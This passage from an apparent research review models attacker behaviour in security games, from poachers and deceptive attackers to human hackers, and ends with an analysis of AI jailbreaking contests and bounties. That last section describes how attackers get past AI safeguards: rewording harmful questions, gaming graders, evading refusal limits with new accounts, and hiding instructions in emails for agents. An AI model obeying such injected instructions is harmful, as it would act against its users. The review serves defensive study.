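The coefficient for past patrol effort was negative in all eight combinations of park and time period, ranging from −0.042 to −0.306. A one-standard-deviation increase in past patrol effort was therefore associated with 4% to 26% lower odds of poaching. When Xu and colleagues replaced past effort with past detections of poaching, the odds were 9% to 40% lower. They conclude that removing snares deters poachers more than walking through an area does, although the coefficient for past detections was stronger in only six of the eight comparisons.

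Xu and colleagues also found that detections in the surrounding cells were associated with more poaching in a cell later. The coefficient was 0.399 for a three-by-three block of cells and 0.562 for a seven-by-seven block. They interpret this as displacement, with poachers moving to nearby areas after losing their snares. If they are right, ordinary quantal response incorrectly predicts where displaced poachers go.

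These results call for caution because Xu and colleagues give no margins of error and some of the estimates for the two parks are almost identical. In the yearly data, for example, both parks have coefficients of −0.306 for past effort and 2.159 for current effort. Data from two parks would be unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so the parks may not provide independent evidence.

Past detections could also have a negative coefficient without deterrence. The model estimates each cell's attractiveness from the same few years, so an unusually bad year will tend to precede years that are better than the cell's average. This effect should be strongest in the yearly data, which have the fewest periods and also gave the largest coefficient. Likewise, poaching that spreads from one cell to the next would look like displacement. Assigning extra patrols at random in an experiment could settle both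 questions.

### Misleading the defender on purpose

A poacher who avoids a cell after losing a snare there is adapting without trying to deceive anyone. A more calculating attacker might realise that the defender is learning from his attacks and choose them to mislead her. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that methods for learning an opponent's payoffs rely crucially on the opponent not doing this.

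Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, worked out how a perfectly rational attacker should lie to a defender who infers his payoffs from the targets he attacks. He consistently acts as if he had different payoffs, and she responds with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium for those. If he can imitate any payoffs, his best lie always leads her to worst-case play, whatever his real payoffs are. He can usually do this by pretending that her losses are his gains.

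In the two-target example game, the attacker would pretend that his payoff is 9 for success at A, 3 for success at B, and −1 for meeting a guard at either. The defender would then raise the coverage of A from 0.625 to 0.714. The attacker would attack B, where his real expected payoff rises from 1.75 to 2.29 and hers falls from −1.5 to −1.86.

The attacker can't trick the defender into guarding B even less, because he can lie only about his own payoffs. If A's coverage were above 0.714, an attack on B would hurt her more than one on A, so she would do better to move some protection back to B, whatever he pretended to want.

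Nguyen and Xu's result also implies a limit on how much the attacker's lie can hurt the defender. A cautious defender without any data would choose worst-case play anyway, so the lie can only deprive her of what she might have gained by learning. In a zero-sum game, the attacker has no reason to lie. But the limit on her loss holds only while he keeps behaving according to his false payoffs.

*Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2020) studies an attacker who stops pretending once the defender has fitted her model. He is perfectly rational, while the other attackers follow quantal response without deception. The defender knows everyone's payoffs but can't tell who made which attack, as is usually true of snares in a park. She therefore fits a single λ to all the attacks and computes her best coverage.

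In the example game, suppose the defender covers A and B equally while collecting data, and 100 honest attackers with λ = 0.76 send 82 attacks to A and 18 to B. The deceptive attacker adds 25 of his own. If he attacked A, the better target, every time, she would see 107 of 125 attacks on A and estimate λ at 0.89. If he attacks B every time, she sees only 82 of 125 on A and estimates λ at 0.32.

She now believes that attackers give little weight to payoffs, so she worries more about the damaging attacks on A. Her best coverage of A rises from 0.70 to 0.76. When he then attacks B, he can expect about 2.5 points instead of 2.2.

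In simulated games with 40 targets, the deceptive attacker could push the estimate of λ very low. He gained significantly from this and the defender lost, and both effects grew with his share of the attacks. But Nguyen, Sinha and He count only the points he gets after the defender has finished learning. In the example game, each of his 25 false attacks gets him 1 point instead of 3, so he gives up 50 points during the deception. He then gains about a third of a point per attack, so he needs roughly 150 later attacks to make up the loss. A large organisation that plans to keep attacking might try this, but a poacher with a few snares has little reason to.

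### Defending against a false record

A defender who uses worst-case play cannot be misled in this way. MATCH doesn't rely on λ either, but the kind of attacker Nguyen and Xu describe could lie about the payoffs MATCH needs.

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, keep the data but account for the deception. In the example, suppose the defender knows that one attacker made 25 of the 125 attacks, but not which ones. Then between 57 and 82 of the 82 attacks on A must have come from the 100 honest attackers, which puts their λ between 0.14 and 0.76. Butler and colleagues narrow such a range by assuming that the deceptive attacker chose the lie that benefits him most. Their program tries different values of λ, works out his best lie for each, and keeps the values for which that lie would have produced the defender's estimate.

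The defender then looks for coverage that does well against both kinds of attacker. She assumes that the deceptive one will choose his best target and that the honest ones have whichever λ in the range hurts her most. In simulations, this gave her a significantly higher payoff than ignoring the deception, and it reduced the deceptive attacker's payoff.

The method requires the defender to know what share of the attacks came from the deceptive attacker, which she could rarely learn from the records in a real park. It also assumes that he expects her to treat the data as truthful. If he expects her to correct for his lie, a different lie may serve him better, and her calculation does not account for that.

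## Experiments with human hackers

An intruder in a computer network starts with one machine and some tools. He has to find the other machines, work out which hold anything valuable, and guess which somebody is watching, whereas a player in the gate game sees every gate and its odds on a screen. Skill may help the intruder choose better than an online worker would, but he also has far more to misjudge. The gate game's results with intelligence experts don't show which effect is larger, because the experts saw the same screen as everyone else.

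How an attacker learns the odds also matters. *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017) cites psychological research in which people took different risks when they learned the odds from experience than when they read a description of them.

### Professional red teams and decoys

The Tularosa study, by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, recruited professional red-teamers, who attack networks to expose their weaknesses. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) reports that there were 130 of them. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), each participant spent two days attacking a copy of the same simulated network, either with or without decoys. In both conditions, the researchers warned some participants that there might be deception and did not warn the others, which made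 four groups.

Deception made the red-teamers slower to move through the network and to attack. Those who believed they were being deceived were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. The researchers assigned the warnings and decoys but not the participants' beliefs, so some people may have started to suspect decoys because they were already stuck.

A perfectly rational intruder who suspects decoys would also take time to check what he has found, so slowing down is not in itself a sign of bounded rationality. The study shows that deception works on professionals, but a defender who wants to model them also needs to know which mistakes they make.

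### Biases planted in a network

The American intelligence research agency IARPA funded a programme called ReSCIND to look for such mistakes. One of its projects was GAMBiT, whose program for estimating an intruder's biases is discussed under prospect theory. In the experiments described in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), skilled attackers had two eight-hour days to break into a simulated company network and steal data. The researchers planted "triggers", items meant to set off a particular bias, in the first and third rounds. The second round had no triggers and served as the control.

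*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* reports results for 61 people who had passed a test of hacking skill, with 19 and 22 in the trigger rounds and 20 in the control. Beltz and colleagues count 20 rather than 22 in the last round. The network had 38 machines, 13 of them on the only route to the deepest targets. Most participants never got past the second of 12 stages on that route, but the control group got further than the trigger groups (p = 0.0495). The control group also aimed 68% of its commands at machines on the route, compared with 50% in the second trigger group, a much clearer difference (p = 0.003).

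The results for single triggers were more mixed. The changes in alerts are in standard deviations of the number of intrusion alerts on one heavily attacked machine:

| Planted item | Intended bias | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with somebody else's login details | Loss aversion | Alerts up 0.99; more activity against the proxy server the notes led to |
| A command altered to close the intruder's session | Confirmation bias | Alerts up 0.53; no increase in login attempts |
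| Ordinary accounts with names that suggest administrator rights | Base-rate neglect | Alerts up 0.35; no change in the use of administrator accounts |
| A password-protected decoy | Sunk-cost fallacy | Alerts down 0.85 |
| Files with eye-catching names | Availability bias | More signs of downloading |

It is doubtful that these effects come from biases. A perfectly rational intruder might also try a planted password if they couldn't tell it was planted. The control network contained no planted items, so the comparison measures the effect of bait. To isolate a bias, the researchers would have needed a second kind of bait that looked equally promising but did not exploit the bias.

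Loss aversion is an especially unreliable label. Here the researchers expected a loss-averse intruder to take a fast, risky shortcut to avoid losing progress, yet the project's program for estimating biases treats loss aversion as a preference for *less* risky actions. Prospect theory is consistent with either, depending on whether the intruder feels ahead or behind, so researchers cannot infer the bias from a single action unless they also know his reference point.

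The groups also took part in different months. Although the control group and the second trigger group came from the same pool of recruits, changes in the set-up or in who was available could explain some of the gap between them.

Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, looked for biases in the attackers. For 33 people from the control group and the second trigger group, they compared scores on four psychological scales with the attack techniques in their network alerts. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did less scanning and moved between machines more. For each standard deviation increase in that score, the estimated rate of movement between machines, relative to scanning, was 2.3 times as high. Twelve links between a scale and a technique were statistically significant.

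The evidence for those links is weaker than it looks, because the counts varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model assumed. In this kind of regression, the extra variation makes the standard errors too small, although Kim and colleagues say it makes their tests more cautious. The usual rough correction nearly doubles the standard errors, and none of the 12 links is then significant. Reflective thinking and one of the two scales for resistance to framing would still predict technique use overall.

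Kim and colleagues also found no significant effect of the triggers or of expertise on the total number of techniques, which was the only outcome their model tested. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that the triggers drew commands away from the route.

### A cleaner test at hacking contests

Another ReSCIND team changed what attackers read about their options but not the options themselves. Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, ran short contests at security conferences in Bangkok and Turin. In one challenge, a website had a page about cats and a page about dogs, and only the dog page had a weakness. Some participants saw a server log in which 60% of the entries were errors on the cat page and 30% were errors on the dog page. The rest saw a log full of irrelevant messages. The researchers expected the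 first group to read too much into the repeated entries and try the cat page first.

In this challenge and a similar one, the experiment detected no significant effect of the log on which page people tried first at either conference. The groups in Bangkok had only seven to nine people, but those in Turin had 26 to 30.

The log did seem to affect how long people stayed. In Bangkok, visits to pages without the weakness averaged 31 seconds for those who had seen the misleading log and 10 seconds for the others (p = 0.016). In Turin, visits to the vulnerable page were shorter with the misleading log, 6 seconds instead of 17 (p = 0.008). Neither result recurred at the other conference, and Hitaj and colleagues call their overall results "slightly contradictory". The p-values appear to treat each page visit as independent. With the 16 people in Bangkok as the unit of analysis, the same test statistic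 would give a p-value of about 0.026.

In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) found evidence of another bias, satisfaction of search, which is the tendency to stop looking after finding something. They gave 17 students with some hacking experience a web application with eight hidden weaknesses. Students who showed the bias found 25% fewer weaknesses than the others, though this is partly true by definition, since people who stop early find less.

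The same students did a second task that came closer to testing prospect theory. After each successful break-in, they could keep their winnings or risk everything on the next stage. Loss aversion had no significant effect on whether they continued, although 17 people are too few to rule out an effect.

There is good evidence that bait and decoys affect skilled attackers, but these experiments don't clearly link the effect to any one bias. Researchers have measured satisfaction of search only in students. The evidence that attackers are especially drawn to lightly guarded targets and weight coverage along an S-shaped curve comes mainly from online workers, who could see the odds on a screen.

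### Choosing by remembered outcomes

An attacker who cannot read the odds can still remember what happened last time. Instance-based learning, a theory developed by the psychologist Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues, builds his choice entirely out of such memories. It is the main rival to quantal response for repeated attacks, and works as follows:

1. Each time the attacker hits a target, he stores the outcome as a memory, called an instance. If the same outcome happens there again, the memory gets stronger.
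2. Every memory has an activation, which measures how easily it comes to mind. For each time the outcome occurred, take the number of rounds since then and raise it to the power −d. Add these up and take the logarithm. The larger d is, the faster he forgets.
3. The activation is lower if the situation was unlike the present one, and some random noise is added to it.
4. The probability of recalling a memory is proportional to exp(activation/τ), where τ depends on the amount of noise. The probabilities for one target's memories add up to 1.
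5. The target's blended value is the average of its remembered outcomes, weighted by these probabilities. He attacks the target with the highest blended value.

The fourth step has the same form as the logit rule, but applies to memories of one target instead of the targets themselves.

Suppose the attacker in the two-target example game has hit A in each of the last four rounds, winning 8 twice and losing 2 twice, and that B has a blended value of 1. This example uses d = 0.5 and τ = 0.35 and leaves out the noise in the third step. If the wins came last, they get 79% of the weight, so A has a blended value of 5.9 and he attacks it again. If the losses came last, they get 79% of the weight, so A has a blended value of only 0.1 and he switches to B.

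Quantal response predicts the same behavior in both cases because A was guarded half the time in each. An attacker with λ = 0.76 who estimates the coverage from those rounds, and knows that B is guarded equally often, attacks A with probability 82% whatever the order. Even SHARP, the model of repeated poaching that adjusts for past success, weights the first round as heavily as the latest.

The two models also make different predictions about what happens when the defender moves her guards. A quantal responder who sees the new coverage reacts at once, but an instance-based attacker goes on as before until he has made enough attacks under the new coverage to outweigh what he remembers. If he meets a guard on his first visit to a target, he may avoid that target long after the guard has gone.

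### Tests against the same choices

Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, tested the theory in a game where 304 online workers attacked a small network for 50 rounds. In each round, players could attack one of five machines or pass. They could see what each machine was worth but not which ones were honeypots, decoys that lost them points. Players averaged 612 points out of a possible 750 against a defender who never moved the honeypots. They averaged 248 against a defender who placed the honeypots at random with fixed probabilities, although always attacking the best machine would have earned about 447. Their lowest average, 173, was against a defender who moved the honeypots based on where she had caught them before.

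Gutierrez and colleagues compared five models of how these players learned. Instance-based learning and a modified form of Thompson sampling did best. In Thompson sampling, the attacker holds a range of beliefs about each machine's payoff, draws one value at random from each range, and attacks the machine with the highest draw.

The players needed no knowledge of computer security, because every attack on a real machine succeeded. Gutierrez and colleagues argue that online workers can stand in for expert hackers once the technical part is removed, because both groups have the same basic cognition. That is plausible for memory and forgetting, but it is an assumption that the experiment cannot test.

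*Adversaries Wising Up* (Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues, 2016) makes a direct comparison with quantal response. The researchers recruited 215 online workers for a longer version of the metro game, in which players could make at least 50 attacks. Players increasingly settled on the station with the highest expected payoff relative to the time it took. Those who kept moving between stations chose worse ones.

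Quantal response with a fixed λ cannot reproduce this improvement. The researchers therefore updated quantal response and SUQR after every ten attacks, using the choices players had just made. With this change, both models predicted the learning about as well as instance-based learning did.

The comparison was not quite even, because the updated models received new data on players' choices every ten attacks, while instance-based learning derived the improvement from its own account of memory. The choice between them may hardly matter to a defender who sees many attacks and can refit her model often, but one who sees few attacks has more use for a theory of how the attacker will change. A sharper test would compare players who had the same wins and losses at a target in a different order, since only instance-based learning predicts that they will behave differently.

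### The missing λ for hackers

None of the experiments with hackers reports a λ or SUQR weights for its participants, so they can't show whether the range of λ in the 2026 simulated decoy study is realistic.

*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) assigns numbers to the Tularosa participants, but these describe traits such as belief, scepticism and experience and are not estimated from individual choices. For the group with no decoys and no warning, the model predicts that 0% of attackers will engage with deception. The paper counts the match with the study's findings as validation, but it is weak evidence for the model because that group had no decoys to engage with.

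λ would be hard to estimate for hackers from the existing data. In the GAMBiT network, an analyst would have to decide what each of the 38 machines was worth to an intruder who had not yet found most of them. If the intruder did not attack a valuable machine because he had never discovered it, his estimated λ would fall as if he had chosen poorly.

A contest could avoid the problem if the organisers gave each machine a published number of points, varied how often each was monitored, and recorded which machines the hackers had found before each attack. Showing the monitoring rates to half of the hackers and leaving the rest to learn them would separate errors in choosing a target from errors in estimating the chance that it is monitored.

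## How people who jailbreak AI models choose and share their attempts

Jailbreaking leaves a clearer record of the attacker's choices than breaking into a network does, because the company that runs the AI model can log every attempt. The attacker sends the model a text prompt, and the model either complies or refuses. A refusal does him little harm, and he can try again within seconds, whereas a poacher who meets a ranger may lose his snares or be arrested.

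Most of the public data come from games, contests and bounty programmes in which companies invite people to attack their models. The rest come from forums and websites where people post jailbreaks, and much of that material dates from 2023.

### Who took part and what they could win

Gandalf is a free online game, run by the security company Lakera, in which players write prompts to make an AI model reveal a password. Each level has a different defence. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) report in *Gandalf the Red* that more than a million people have played since May 2023. In an experiment in October and November 2024, they randomly assigned each player to one of three AI models and one of three versions of the game. The players' only reward was access to the next level. Two projects from 2023, HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust, had already collected attacks from the public in a similar way.

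*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on nearly every harmful question in a field. Participants had to get a model guarded by filters to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the model answered. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated.

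The company Gray Swan runs public contests with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one held in March and April 2025. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents, which could use tools to do things such as buy goods or look up records. Participants could win prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model.

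*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest in indirect prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking. The attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that someone else's agent will read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and show no sign of it in its reply to the user.

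| Record | People | Reward | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf experiment | 15,448 | None | 279,675 prompts (18 each) | At most 1% beat the last level |
| Anthropic bounty | About 183 active | $95,000 in total | About 4,720 hours (26 each) | No universal jailbreak |
| Agent contest | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 in prizes | 1.8 million attempts (about 900 each) | Over 62,000 successes |
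| Injection contest | 464 | $40,000 in prizes | 271,588 attempts (585 each) | 8,648 successes |

The prizes in each contest averaged about $86 per person, and the bounty averaged about $20 an hour. That is low pay for hundreds of attempts or dozens of hours of work, so money probably mattered most to people who expected to win a large share of it.

Gray Swan has since run the injection contest regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and more in April, June, July and August, as well as a separate three-week bounty with large prizes.

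### Persistence after refusals

The table shows how much effort each defence in the Gandalf game required. It covers players who faced OpenAI's GPT-4 in the version of the game that resembles an ordinary chatbot. A session is one player's attempts at one level, and the last column counts only sessions in which the player got the password.

| Defence | Sessions that failed | Average prompts in a successful session |
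|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4 |
| Short instruction to keep the password secret | 20% | 4.7 |
| The same, with a filter for certain words | 43% | 16.4 |
| The same, with a second AI model as a checker | 39% | 13.9 |
| Long, detailed instruction | 93% | 33.9 |
| Long instruction, filter and checker together | 78% | 86.6 |

Attempts against the combined defence fail less often than attempts against the long instruction alone, even though the combined defence contains that instruction. This is probably because only players who had beaten every earlier level could attempt the combined defence.

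Many players also seem to have quit between levels. In the chatbot version, 24.4% of players beat every level before the last, but only 0.7% (2.9% of those who qualified) beat the last one too. However, with two of the three AI models, about a fifth of the sessions at the last level succeeded, though none did with the third. Most people who qualified therefore probably never sent a prompt at the last level.

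The players who succeeded had usually been refused several times first. Pfister and colleagues took sessions in which the final prompt got past every defence they tested, and ran the earlier prompts through the same defences. A rule that ended a session after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of these players. On a real service, someone could get around this rule by opening a new conversation or account.

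Anthropic's participants worked against stricter filters, which also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the company's chat website. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against the hours 69 participants reported. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that people may have overstated their hours.

In both Gray Swan contests, about 3% of attempts succeeded. The injection contest's average of 585 attempts per person is an undercount, because the organisers removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model in the same scenario. Repeating an attack can make sense, since an AI model doesn't always respond in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a prompt will never work.

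### A few people find most of what works

Dziemian and colleagues found that contributions to the injection contest followed a Pareto distribution, in which a small number of people account for a large share of the total, so averages per person can mislead. They also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the groups came from one person each. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models.

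Older data from forums have a similar pattern. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 803 user accounts. Of those accounts, 28 kept posting for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. These 3.5% of accounts supplied about 18% of the prompts, while the others averaged 1.5 each.

Participants in Anthropic's programme filed 113 reports, so at least 70 of the 183 active people filed none. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, the best participant's reports together answered six questions.

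The questions also varied in difficulty. More than 30 reports met the half-detail standard on the easiest question, but only four met it on the hardest. A participant's score therefore depended partly on which questions Anthropic had chosen.

The overall success rate in the injection contest stayed roughly constant, and successes against each model rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. Participants may still have improved, because weaker newcomers may have joined and the organisers added new scenarios in a second wave, which could have offset any gains. Successes against several models rose faster for a while, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that someone may have found an effective method during those periods and reused it.

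### Choosing which model to attack

The injection contest also offers some evidence about how attackers choose among models. Participants could switch freely between models. The website hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each person, so participants could learn which models were weak only by attacking them.

About 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini received about 19,600 attempts, slightly fewer than the average of 20,900 per model, and Opus received about 12,000. A perfectly rational attacker who knew the success rates and wanted as many successes as possible would have sent every attempt to Gemini.

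Most participants probably didn't know that Gemini was the weak model. Most of the models had 130 to 160 attackers each, so a typical participant tried only about four of the 13. Someone who did try Gemini could still have missed its weakness, because at a success rate of 8.5%, 20 attempts in a row would all fail 17% of the time if the attempts were independent. Their situation resembles the gate game in which players had to estimate the coverage from five rounds of observation.

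Participants may also have had reasons to spread their attempts, such as prizes for breaking many different models. The attempt counts alone can't show whether they did so for such reasons or because they didn't know the odds.

### Copying and adapting

Of the 279,675 prompts in the Gandalf experiment, 246,401 were unique, so about 12% repeated the exact text of another prompt. The figure is 6% if we count only repeats sent to the same level, AI model and version of the game. These numbers don't measure copying between people very well, because two players can independently think of the same short question, one player can send it twice, and someone who copies a long prompt may change a few words.

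The contests provide better evidence about adaptation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found many groups of successful attacks that were nearly identical except for the harmful request. One template shared by such a group worked on 58% of the tasks tested with one Google model and on 33% with each of two models from other companies.

In the injection contest, each of the four most widely effective templates came from a single person, so contestants mostly reused their own. That makes sense when people compete for prizes, because sharing a working method helps rivals. The fifth template came from nine people, who may have copied one another or drawn on the same well-known technique.

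Knowing the general idea behind an attack doesn't seem to help much. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, and most attempts combined several. Attempts that used the most successful strategy worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Success depended much more on which model people attacked.

Copying an attack's exact text can be far more useful, particularly if the attack has already worked on a well-defended model. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tested them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. So if one of the few people who can break the strongest models shares a method, it could be valuable to other attackers.

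### How fast a shared method spreads

Researchers know more about where people share jailbreaks than about how quickly others take them up. *Do Anything Now* found that sharing was moving from ordinary online communities to websites that collect prompts. *PrompTrend* (2025) monitored several platforms and found 42.9% of its jailbreaks first on Discord, a chat service. Attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time in tests, compared with 2.1% for attacks from Reddit, a forum site, and 1.3% for attacks from GitHub, where programmers share code.

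The inventor of a jailbreak may share it in a private group for weeks before anyone posts it in a public channel, so the place where a researcher first sees it isn't necessarily where it started.

The website JailbreakChat let users upload jailbreaks and vote on whether they worked, and those votes are the closest thing to a measure of how jailbreaks spread. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) recovered the votes on 76 jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of the site, dated between February and December 2023. Popularity shifted from one jailbreak to another over that period.

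Piet and colleagues treat the day when a jailbreak had the most net votes as the day it appeared, and discard its earlier votes. Their dataset therefore can't show how long a jailbreak took to become popular.

We also can't tell from the votes which jailbreaks people used, so Piet and colleagues assume there are two kinds of user, each making half of the attempts. Novices choose a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes, which is Luce's ratio rule with votes in place of payoffs. Experienced users choose a jailbreak with probability proportional to how fast its votes are rising. Both rules are plausible, but nobody has checked them against what visitors to the site copied.

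### What happens after a block

When a developer blocks a jailbreak method, the people using it can give up, adapt it or look for another. None of these records tracks individual users of a public service before and after a block, so the evidence about what they do is indirect.

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data they collected. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own classifications kept that share low, and they conclude that general-purpose jailbreaks change slowly.

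This is weaker evidence about adaptation than it appears. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset came from the assumed voting rules, so the timing of the change partly reflects those rules. The detector also never ran on a live service, so nobody was trying to get around it. People who know a filter has just blocked them might change their methods much faster.

A new version of a model can block many old attacks, but not all of them. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest against both Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The success rate was 45% on the older model and 16% on the newer one. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because some of the attacks were written for the older model and none for the newer one.

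Anthropic's programme is the best evidence of what skilled people do when familiar methods fail. Participants tried well-known jailbreak templates, but the established universal ones did not appear among the successful attacks. In the best reports, participants mostly reworded a harmful question until it looked harmless, or got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading system that decided who got paid, and that attackers tend to target the weakest component.

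That lesson may not apply to people who want the information itself. A participant could earn a bounty with an answer that satisfied the grader but would be of little use to somebody trying to make a weapon. The payment rule also gave participants no reason to improve an answer once it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

### Why people do it

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) is based on 28 in-depth interviews with people who were attacking language models soon after chatbots became widely available. They said they were motivated by curiosity, fun and concern about the technology, as well as professional and social reasons. The study defines the activity as non-malicious, so it can't show how common harmful aims are. It also describes the work as a team effort rather than a contest in which people keep successful templates to themselves.

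*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports more recent interviews with people who study attacks on AI models. Their reasons for doing this work included gaps in the technology, pressures from their organisations and a wish to make models safer. Some became interested after seeing users get around safeguards and post the conversations online. The researchers' motives may differ from those of the users they were watching.

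Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites that an earlier dataset had labelled as jailbreaks. They excluded 1,036 as single-purpose role-play, often long stories meant to get explicit content from a poorly guarded model. The excluded prompts all came from one website, FlowGPT, so they don't represent jailbreakers in general. But they suggest that many people there wanted entertainment that developers had prohibited, and had little interest in a method for getting a model to answer every forbidden question.

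Money and status are harder to separate, because the agent contest ranked participants on several public leaderboards and paid prizes according to the rankings. Gandalf attracted more than a million players without paying them. But most of them spent only a short time on a harmless puzzle, so their enjoyment doesn't explain why someone would spend 26 hours on questions about weapons.

### The people these records miss

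Jailbreaking appears to be rare among ordinary users. Piet and colleagues assembled about 19,700 prompts from a public chatbot as examples of normal use and found that 54 of them, or 0.3%, were jailbreaks. The true share may be higher, because they checked only the prompts that drew a toxic response from another AI model. Contests and bounties therefore attract an unusual minority, who are likely to be more skilled and persistent than the average user.

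Anthropic narrowed its group further by asking applicants open-ended questions, having an AI model score the answers for effort, skill and ethics, and inviting those with high scores. Most of the people it invited had tried to jailbreak models before, and some hunted bounties full-time. Screening for ethics is sensible when the task involves weapons, but it excludes the kind of person the filters are supposed to stop.

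A later Anthropic programme, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), used eight questions and asked participants to report how long each jailbreak had taken to develop. When counting attack attempts, the researchers included only users who had more than 5% of their prompts refused, because the others might have joined for a different purpose. This rule would also exclude anyone careful enough to avoid nearly all refusals, the kind of attacker a defender would especially want to know about.

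Contest participants also usually know more than real attackers would. In the injection contest, they saw the agent's whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, and got immediate feedback. Real attackers would usually have to find this information themselves. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn with the agent.

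The largest gap in the public records is people who succeed and tell nobody. Dziemian and colleagues passed the contest attacks on to the developers of the affected models, and gave the full dataset to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Anyone who wants to keep using a method therefore has good reason to avoid entering such a contest or posting on a forum that developers may be reading. These people might be more persistent than contestants, because they need the answer, or they might give up sooner and look for it elsewhere. An attacker model fitted to the public records would describe people who were willing to let others see their attempts.

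## Which attacker model fits a jailbreak community

To fit an attacker model to such records, an analyst first has to decide what counts as a target. It could be the AI model, because if one company's model refuses a request, the attacker can try another company's. It could also be the jailbreak method, because the attacker can change the prompt and stay with the same model.

### Jailbreaking as a security game

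If the targets are methods, the terms translate as follows:

| Security game | Jailbreaking | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Jailbreak method | People invent new ones, so nobody has a complete list |
| Coverage | Probability that the safeguards block the method | Attackers can learn it only by trying |
| Attacker's reward | The answer itself, prize money, fun or status | It differs between people, and logs don't show it |
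| Attacker's penalty | Wasted time or a banned account | It is often close to zero |
| Limited number of guards | Limited tolerance for refusing harmless requests | One filter can block many methods at once |
| Defender's loss from an attack | Harm done with the answer | It grows if other people copy the method |

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, describe jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game with a perfectly rational attacker, who sees each reply from the AI model and chooses the best follow-up. If a jailbreak succeeds, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. Every other outcome, including a block, gives both 0. The attacker's expected payoff from a method is therefore the probability that it works, and he has no reason to stop even if the safeguards block 99% of attempts.

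Deterrence becomes possible again if each attempt takes the attacker a little time or effort. If an attempt takes a minute and the answer would save him 100 minutes of other work, he should stop once his chance of success per attempt falls below 1%.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models the attacker entirely in terms of time. It assumes that each person planning large-scale harm will spend a certain amount of time on the attempt, and that safeguards use up some of that time. If getting past the safeguards takes an attacker 40 days, then after 60 days he is as likely to succeed as he would have been after 20 days with an unguarded model. A ban delays him by the time it takes to get a new account. This attacker never chooses between targets, so the analyst doesn't have to list any. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy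 with highly uncertain parameters, and they did not fit it to anyone's behaviour.

The missing list is a serious problem for the other models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and counted more than 100 million ways to combine them. Many of those combinations must be near-copies, so unless the analyst groups them by technique, ordinary quantal response would make the same mistake as it did with the two doors of one airport terminal.

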